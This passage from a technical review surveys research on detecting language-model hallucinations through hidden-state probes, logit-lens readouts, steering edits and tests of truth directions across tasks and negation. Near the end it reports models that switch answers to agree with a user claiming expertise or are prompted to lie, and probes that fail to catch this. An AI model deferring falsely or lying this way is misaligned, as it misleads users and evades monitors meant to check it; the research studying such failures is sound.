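| Qwen | 0.096 | −1.349 | 0.536 |
| Delphi | 0.116 | −1.591 | 0.347 |

The probe's poor scores don't show that hidden states lack the information. The probe had to fit a weight for every coordinate of the hidden state from only 1,152 training examples, with another 384 used to decide when to stop training. R² also penalises predictions that are in the right order but on the wrong scale, while AUROC does not. The target was a gap between two models' predictions on web text, rather than the correctness of an answer. Still, a probe with little training data can be much worse than the single number it is meant to improve on. Disagreement, the best predictor here, uses only outputs but requires running more than one model.

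### Overconfidence in frontier models

Recent commercial models are overconfident too, judging by their behaviour. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol whether each of 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of hallucination and how likely that was. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. Its confidence was still informative, because errors were roughly three times as frequent among the remaining 12%.

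GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that returns a probability for each verdict, was similar. It gave 65% of its decisions a confidence of at least 0.9 but got only 77% of those right. When it judged whether a response was consistent with a source text, its accuracy stayed below 50% at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

These percentages are not comparable with the confident fractions of the open-weight models. The cut-off of 0.9 is much looser than an entropy of 0.1, GPT-6 Sol states its confidence in words and numbers rather than providing token probabilities, and both models were judging other systems' text. The results are evidence that high confidence is still a poor guarantee of correctness in late 2026. However, they measure only behaviour, so they do not show whether either model's hidden states separate its errors from its correct decisions.

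## Interventions that show which errors hidden states register

Probes show only correlations, so researchers also change a network's internal states while it runs and measure the effect on the output. Their experiments suggest that hidden states mainly register whether the model is using something it learned about the subject. This signal is strong when the model has learned little about the subject, but output confidence is usually low in those cases too. Hidden states and output confidence are both much weaker signals when the model makes an error about a familiar subject.

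### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang and colleagues build on an account of factual recall that Mor Geva and three co-authors published in 2023. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it has three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the hidden states at the tokens of Obama's name with information about him, whether or not the prompt asks for it.
2. In the middle layers, attention blocks move some of this information to the last token, "of", where the model will choose its next word.
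3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, which gives "Honolulu" a high logit.

Researchers can test each step by breaking it. For example, they can stop the last token from attending to the name. If the answer depended on information about Obama, the output probabilities will change a lot. Cheang and colleagues measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the normal set of next-token probabilities, Q is the set after blocking, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

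JS = ½ Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i)

It is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when P and Q have no tokens in common.

### Errors with and without a link to the subject

Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts to ask LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly. For each of its 8,787 errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured the divergence. They called an error associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

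The paper's example of an associated error, that Obama was born in Chicago, relies on a link between the two names that is common in training text. The link is easy to misapply. The paper's example of a correct use is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The experiment's four kinds of fact did not include birthplaces, so the example only illustrates the idea.

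The next table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA. Each probe was trained on 1,000 errors of one kind and 1,000 correct answers.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
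| Probability of the answer token | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes do well on unassociated errors because little information about the subject reaches the last token. That token's hidden state then mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone in a category such as "father". By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. The same lack of information spreads the output over many possible names, so unassociated errors tend to have high entropy, which is why token probability alone reaches 0.86.

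So the internal signal is strongest where output confidence already works fairly well. The probe's lead over token probability is larger on associated errors (0.20, compared with 0.07 on other errors), but only because token probability is no better than guessing there. Sampling five answers reduces the lead on associated errors to 0.07. Mistral shows the same pattern. Its last-token probe scores 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on other errors, while token probability scores 0.46 and 0.89.

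An overall score would hide this weakness, because associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated errors would average 0.89 on the natural mix. But associated errors matter disproportionately in practice, because they tend to concern better-known people. For subjects with the fewest page views, 1% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For subjects with the most, the shares were 14% and 34%.

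Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to refuse prompts it would get wrong. They fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. On new prompts, the tuned model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. When the model was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. These results show that a model has much more difficulty learning to refuse associated errors than unassociated ones, though one short round of training on 2,000 examples doesn't prove that it could never learn to do so.

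### What the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee part of this result, because they defined associated errors as those that depend on attention to the subject. They regard two other interventions as independent evidence, one corrupting the hidden states at the subject's tokens and the other corrupting those at the last token. Both had a strong effect on correct answers and associated errors and a weaker one on unassociated errors. But corrupting the subject's hidden states removes much the same information as blocking attention to them, so the first intervention is less independent than it seems.

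The labels also partly select for confidence. Suppose blocking attention leaves the probability spread over generic names, and information about the subject moves a fraction of it onto one name that previously had almost none. The divergence is 0.93 if that fraction is 0.98, but only 0.11 if it is 0.2. An error therefore needs a fairly concentrated output to have a high divergence. Since the cut-off is the average divergence for correct answers, associated errors will tend to be about as confident as correct answers. An AUROC near 0.5 for token probability is close to what this selection alone would produce.

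The weak result for hidden states is more informative. Selecting errors with strong reliance on the subject removes reliance as a clue, but it would not remove a separate signal of truth if one existed. The probe could still have used such a signal, yet it reached only 0.69. Even that score may partly reflect other clues. For example, if birth dates made up a larger share of the associated errors than of the correct answers, a probe could score higher by detecting the type of question.

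Two measurements made without blocking anything also support the distinction between associated and unassociated errors. In layers 10 to 15, the hidden states at the subject's tokens were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers. Page views, which come from outside the model, also separate unassociated errors from correct answers but don't separate associated errors from correct answers. Both results fit the view that hidden states reflect how much the model learned about a person.

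### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, each a direction in the hidden state. They found some features that responded to people, films, cities and songs the model knew, and others that responded to ones it didn't. These features influence whether the model answers. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions about familiar names, and strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

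Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model said that Michael Jordan played basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

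This mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that the model recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, although it had not learned which papers he wrote. A detector that reads familiarity from hidden states would rate a wrong answer like this as safe. Geometric margin has a similar weakness because it also measures closeness to something the model has learned.

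Familiarity can still reveal something that entropy misses. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared two prompts in Phi-2, an open-weight model with 2.7 billion parameters. One was "Mount Cook, the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps, rises to", and the other replaced Mount Cook with the nonexistent Mount Silverhorn. The model gave a specific height for both, with entropies of 2.14 for Mount Cook and 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn.

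Tuomi subtracted one prompt's hidden state from the other's and passed the difference through the output layer to list the tokens most associated with each prompt. The tokens for Mount Cook included "volcano" and "climbers", while those for Mount Silverhorn were only numbers such as 1100 and 1200. When the prompts paired real scientists with invented ones, the real names likewise yielded tokens related to facts about the person, while the invented names yielded fragments of the name.

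These are a few hand-picked pairs tested in one small model, and their entropies are far above the usual cut-off for a confident error. Entropy was lower for the real inventors (1.5 to 2.5) than for the invented ones (3.4 to 6.3). The Mount Cook example shows that entropy can fail to separate a real name from an invented one, but not that hidden states can identify a wrong answer about a real mountain.

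### Answers that are readable but not selected

A model that gives a wrong answer may have computed the right one partway through the network. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases by comparing the middle of the network with the end. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. For each question, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer had the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. Depending on the model, the correct token failed this test on 358 to 426 questions.

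For each of these failures, they tried to read the correct token from the hidden states at 40% to 90% of the network's depth. They used a trained probe, the logit lens (which applies the output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer), and a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. A failure counted as readable if the correct token scored higher than every decoy. There were up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, for example, the decoys came from other birthplaces.

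| Method | Share of failures that were readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Corrected logit lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three methods | 10–16% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

Picking one of nine tokens at random would succeed 11% of the time, close to the result for the probe trained on random labels. The other methods clearly do better, so the middle layers contain some information about the correct answer that the output does not express. This information may not be knowledge of the fact itself, since a Polish name may be enough to favor "Warsaw" over eight cities from other countries. The test also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it cannot be used to detect hallucinations.

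Ruscio and Thompson describe what happens at the end of the network with the selection margin. If a is the correct token and b is its strongest rival,

M = z_a − z_b

where z is a token's logit. The model selects the correct token if M is positive. With logits of 4 and 6, the margin is −2, and the rival is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

Since a logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h and the token's output weights, the researchers can raise z_a by moving h in the direction of those weights. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let π = h · u be how far h already extends along it. They replace h with

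h + (T − π)u

where T is the typical value of π when the model answers correctly. Suppose the answer's weights have length 2, π is 2 and T is 4. The edit raises the answer's logit from 4 to 8. The rival's logit may rise too, because its weights usually point partly in the same direction. If it gains 0.6 for each unit of movement, it rises from 6 to 7.2, and the correct token now wins with a margin of 0.8. If the rival had started at 7, it would have risen to 8.2 and stayed ahead.

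In the eight models, the edit made the correct token win in 83% to 92% of failures. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction worked in at most 0.6%, and adjusting the rival's logit worked in 3% to 8%. The edit worked less well in some of the newer Qwen3 models, with success rates ranging from 47% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion.

These high success rates are weak evidence about what the models know, because the researchers supply the answer when they choose the direction. A useful control would be to raise the logit of a decoy in the same way. If the model then output the decoy about as often, the success rates would mainly reflect how the output layer works. Other results already suggest this. The edit did not depend on the answer being readable. Under the logit lens, it worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often on readable failures than on unreadable ones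 with a similar starting margin, so a readable answer was not one that the model had nearly given.

When the models continued from the corrected first token, only 31% to 38% of the former failures ended in a correct full answer. If the answer is "John Adams", the edit can produce "John", but the model has to choose the next token without the edit and may continue with a different John. Some of the successes may be answers that are only one token long. Studies that measure only the first token can therefore make an intervention look more effective than it is.

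Another experiment copied hidden states from one prompt to another, so the researchers did not have to choose an answer direction. For 18 to 45 questions per model, they found one prompt format that produced the correct answer and another that did not. They copied the last token's hidden state, three quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one. The correct first token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. The hidden state therefore already contained the question-specific information that made the successful format work before the last quarter of the layers.

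Common tokens also have some advantage at the output layer. When Ruscio and Thompson replaced each final hidden state with the average over all questions, the average favored the wrong token over the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures, and tokens frequent in ordinary text tended to have higher logits. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the correct token in only 2% to 5% of failures, because the correct token usually lacked support of its own.

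The current version of the paper corrects an error that affected many of the original numbers. The software returned a final hidden state that it had already rescaled for the output layer, and the original code rescaled it again. The top choice from the resulting logits matched the model's own only 16% to 88% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Agreement was lowest for Qwen2.5-3B, where the original version had found that the edit almost never worked. The edit's revised success rate is 91%, although the prompts and the selection of failures also changed. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their claim that models fall into two types. Researchers who read the final hidden state in other studies could make the same mistake, but they can easily catch it by checking that the saved state reproduces the model's own logits.

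### Certain errors about facts the model can state

Language models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence to questions that they answer correctly in another context. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) first selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five random samples. They then asked each question again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. Finally, they checked whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer exceeded a threshold chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones.

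Between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. After the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the chat version's errors had one above 0.9. Both cutoffs are lower than the threshold used for the confident fraction.

Any threshold on an imperfect measure will let some errors through, so these figures alone do not show that high-certainty errors are a distinct kind. Comparing two introductions gives better evidence. Of the questions that produced high-certainty errors under either introduction, 7% to 36% did so under both, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 2% to 13%. The overlap was greater than chance in every comparison. High-certainty errors are therefore partly a stable property of particular questions, and a monitor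 that relies on uncertainty will keep missing them.

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts and measured how often models fail on facts they can state. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly in all six attempts. Even requests for accuracy could cause errors. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

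All six answers in the knowledge test came from the same prompt format, so passing the test shows that a model can state a fact reliably in one context, but not that it would do so in most contexts. Some of the facts that passed might count as encoded but not known under the stricter tests of Calderon and colleagues.

To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal states. If F is the average state for correct answers and H is the average for hallucinated ones, they replaced a state h with

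h + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength. They did this in the 48 attention heads, the parallel parts of attention blocks, that best separated the two groups. Unlike Ruscio and Thompson's edit, this vector does not contain the answer to the question. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts that the model had shown it could state, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports the idea that the first group involves knowledge the model failed to use. Still, steering left at least 79% of those errors uncorrected, and the successes in the second group suggest either that some labels were wrong or that steering sometimes turns one guess into a luckier one.

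Hidden states contain some information about these errors. When a linear probe trained to distinguish them from correct answers under one type of prompt was tested under the others, its performance fell by less than 5%. On the errors the model also made with high certainty, a probe trained for the purpose outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%. These probes read the hidden state after the model has produced its answer, so they can use the answer itself. Cheang and colleagues' probes read it before the answer appears, which may partly explain their lower scores on associated errors.

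### Errors that rephrasing can correct

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) rephrased questions to divide wrong answers into three types in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* An error is a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer to at least one equivalent version of the question. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. An error is a confabulation if the model never gives the right answer to any version and never expresses doubt. If the model never gives the right answer but expresses doubt at least once, the error is classed as expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not count as a hallucination.

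Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4% and the share of expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So in most cases where the model seemed to lack the fact, it could express doubt when invited to, without anyone reading its hidden states.

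The test for a semantic illusion is lenient. With ten paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, the model has 150 chances to answer correctly. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 1% chance of guessing right each time would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are not independent, but lucky guesses probably account for some semantic illusions. In a typical illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer.

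Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and scored them separately on each type. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of confabulations. Steering produced a similar difference in *HACK*. The seven detection methods that rely on uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations under the answer-only instructions. When the instructions also invited the model to express doubt, few confabulations remained, and these methods missed half of them.

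Of the uncertainty methods, those that use internal states detected confabulations best, and they did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that hidden states register missing knowledge more clearly than misused knowledge. The result does not show that hidden states detect low-entropy errors, because Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it contains no words of doubt, regardless of its token probabilities.

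The comparison is also based on four internal-state methods, two of which appear in other groups too because they combine several signals. The detection score is the share of errors that a method flags, and it does not count correct answers flagged by mistake. A method with a low threshold for flagging errors can therefore rank first without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

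## Tests of transfer to new facts, subjects and tasks

A probe is useful as a monitor only if it works on questions that nobody has labelled. Most of the AUROCs reported so far come from new questions of the same kind as the training questions, but people ask a chatbot many other kinds. In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one set of examples and score it on a different set. Probes trained on simple true-or-false statements usually still work when the topic changes, and they can still work on statements containing "not" if researchers take the hidden states from a deep enough layer. They often fail when the task changes, for example from trivia to arithmetic.

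"Transfer" covers changes of very different sizes:

| What changes | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | "Paris is in France" | "Tokyo is in Japan" |
| The relation | A question about a capital | A question about a continent |
| The wording | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" |
| The dataset | One collection of trivia | Another collection of trivia |
| The task | A trivia question | A word problem in arithmetic |
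| The writer | A sentence that a researcher prepared | The model's own answer |

A readout can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Liang and colleagues' geometric margin worked on new wordings of their planted codes, but it performed close to chance when they used centres from questions about capitals to judge answers about continents.

### Negated statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an influential early case for truth directions. They ran simple statements through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the full stop. Within a set of similar statements, the hidden states of true and false statements separated along a line. A direction fitted on one topic often separated true from false statements on another, even when the training statements compared numbers and the test statements gave translations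 of Spanish words.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether wording could explain this by training classifiers on only the letters and words of the statements. On number comparisons, they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, presumably because a statement that starts "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe's high score on number comparisons is therefore little evidence about the model. But the classifiers trained on number comparisons scored only 0.49 on the translations, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the wording classifiers.

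Negated statements were harder to classify. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's method failed on statements to which Levinstein and Herrmann had added "not". Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. Marks and Tegmark found that in some layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negations.

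They suggest that a probe may pick up close association as well as truth. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so association and truth agree in "Paris is in France" but disagree in "Paris is not in France". Suppose the hidden state contains a value a for association and a value t for truth:

| Statement | a | t | a + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 |
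| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained on the first two rows can use a, t or their sum, because each separates those rows perfectly. On the negated rows, t has an AUROC of 1, the sum has 0.5, and a has 0 because it ranks every pair backwards. If the training data includes both plain and negated statements, only t works. A probe that relies on association would also miss many associated hallucinations.

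Whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

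At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and one that stays the same under negation accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the second direction dominated. Lennart Bürger and two co-authors proposed in 2024 that models represent truth in a plane containing both directions, but they examined only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that the plane is a transitional stage in the network's computation.

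Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute negation failures to weak models. They trained probes on six topics, tested them on negated statements about the same topics, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in that model's chat version. More capable models may well represent truth more consistently, but the study probed only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B it used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the chat version. Probing a deeper layer might have removed some of the failures.

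### Comparing directions between tasks

The cosine of the angle between two truth directions is a common measure of their similarity. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the directions for two datasets have a cosine of 0.12. Suppose also that, in each dataset, the average hidden states for right and wrong answers are three standard deviations apart along that dataset's own direction, and that the hidden states spread equally in all directions around both averages. If a probe uses the first dataset's direction on the second dataset, the averages along that direction are only 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 standard deviations apart.

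If the spread follows a bell curve, a separation of s standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference varies √2 times as much as either score alone. The probe's AUROC is Φ(2.12), or 0.98, on its own dataset and Φ(0.25), or 0.60, on the other. With a cosine of 0.5 it would still be 0.86.

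Azizian and colleagues measured such cosines for probes trained on models' own answers. They used seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and three chat models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most cosines were below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on other datasets than on their own. Probes did transfer among three sets of general-knowledge questions. The directions for two of these sets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine above 0.7. Probes for biology and arithmetic transferred less well.

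The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for these results. The researchers call directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and in the example above it would preserve most of the AUROC. They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates of the hidden state, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because the fitting method can choose almost arbitrarily among coordinates that vary together.

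Cosine itself is a poor guide when some coordinates vary much more than others. Imagine two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −0.78), whose cosine is 0.12. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.01, both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, and the probes rank answers in nearly the same order. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a weighted cosine. For probes w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, it is

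w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC on a new dataset with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely track those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. Calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new dataset, so a user cannot use it to predict whether a probe will fail on unlabelled questions.

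Some of the differences between tasks may come from the datasets themselves. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured directions in sentence embeddings, which a separate model computes from finished text without using the hidden states of the model that wrote it. On standard benchmarks, detection had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.99 within a domain and 0.50 across domains, and the average cosine between directions was −0.07. Marín suspects that the invented answers have stylistic quirks that differ from one benchmark to another.

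### Harder statements and different instructions

Truth directions also change with how much work it takes to evaluate a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts about cities with statements that count cities, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

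It is unclear whether the probes or the models failed on the hardest statements, because Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could judge them correctly. When a prompt asked whether an equation with three operations was correct, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59. If a model cannot work out the answer in one pass, its hidden states contain no truth value for a probe to detect.

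When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth direction changed for simple facts too, becoming nearly perpendicular to the original. Probes trained without the instruction lost much of their AUROC at some layers when tested with it. However, different instructions gave similar directions, and using an instruction in both training and testing sometimes improved transfer. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes trained on bare statements can also perform poorly on chat-formatted text, which is a reason to train a probe on the format it will monitor.

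### From prepared statements to a model's own answers

For detecting hallucinations, the most important transfer is from sentences someone else wrote to answers the model generates. Lee and colleagues found that the two gave nearly perpendicular mean shifts in one model. Azaria and Mitchell tested this transfer in 2023 on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated the experiment and found that the probe had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of 64%. Raising the threshold for calling a sentence true from 0.5 to 0.89 increased accuracy to 73%. The probe's ranking of sentences had transferred better than its threshold, and finding the new threshold required labelled examples.

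The same paper made the prepared statements harder to classify. Azaria and Mitchell had created false statements by inserting random wrong values, which could produce absurd claims such as a zebra that flies. The new versions used wrong values that were plausible according to the model. The original probes' accuracy on Llama 2 7B fell from about 83% to 74% at the best layer, which suggests that they had relied partly, but not entirely, on implausibility.

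Accuracy fell much further on the models' own answers to TriviaQA. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions the model got right about half the time. They trained probes on answers from all but one of the trivia websites in the dataset and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer they tried, for both Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b.

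This is a strict test because a question's difficulty gives no clue to whether a particular answer is right. Every question in the test produced both right and wrong answers, so repeated sampling would have revealed the model's uncertainty. The result therefore applies to telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's sampled answers vary, and it does not cover errors the model makes consistently.

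Bao and colleagues report a more favourable result for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on simple prepared statements and used it to filter 20 sampled answers per TriviaQA question. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. By these figures, it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

The filter clearly worked better than chance, but it let through nearly two thirds of the errors. It could also use differences in difficulty between questions, which the stricter test removed. Bao and colleagues report no results for a filter based on the model's own confidence, so their experiment does not show that hidden states were needed.

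*Grounding Probes*, which uses a second model to read finished responses, found good transfer to question answering in the HaluEval benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943, but weaker transfer to dialogue and summaries. The default threshold also worked less well on the new data, as it had for Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

### Training on many datasets

Training a probe on more varied data should make it less likely to rely on clues that work for only one task. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and three co-authors in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) used a smaller mixture, training detectors for Qwen3 models on two question-answering datasets and testing them on a third. Neither its new method nor an ordinary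 linear probe transferred reliably.

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their seven datasets and tested them on the seventh. For every held-out dataset, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on that dataset. A more flexible design with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe. They also could not recover the held-out dataset's direction with the best weighted sum of the other six directions.

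They also tried to keep the probe from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar dataset. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average and around 70% on some datasets. A stricter way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

A probe trained on all seven datasets together was only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. Azizian and colleagues conclude that truth has a different geometry in each task. Ying and colleagues obtained a similar result but propose that general and specialised directions coexist, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

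The main test used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. They failed on two kinds of dishonest answer, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the types together did about as well on each type as the best specialised probe.

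The joint probe was trained on every type of falsehood it was tested on, so its success is not evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar one. It might also be little more than several specialised probes added together. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as joint training. However, the sum of seven perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of only 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, its AUROC would be only 0.79. If a joint probe nearly matches the specialised ones, then the directions overlap somewhat, the separation is wider than in the example, or the hidden states are spread very unevenly.

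Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence for both kinds of direction. They trained a probe on all types, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. This gave several perpendicular directions that each worked across all types. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and up to 1.00 on the other types. After removing these directions, they still found others that worked on one type but were close to guessing on the rest.

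Steering provided little evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses the general direction when it answers factual questions. Moving the model's internal states along specialised directions raised the log of the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by 0.05 on average, while moving them along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the probability ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93, so neither would correct many errors.

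The failure on answers that defer to the user is relevant to hallucinations because the model may have been able to give the right answer. But the labels record whether the model changed its answer, not whether the new answer was false, so a probe for factual truth would not necessarily detect the change. Chat training seems to contribute to the failure. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on factual and other statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers before chat training and 0.62 after.

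### How mixing subjects hides errors

Some detectors calculate a statistic from the geometry of the hidden states and need no training on right and wrong answers. Their scores can still shift with the subject. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three such statistics on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appeared in a list, and changed one property of the answers at a time.

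Two of the statistics start from a matrix of dot products between the hidden states of an answer's m tokens. If λ_i are the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the hidden states extend in each of m perpendicular directions, then

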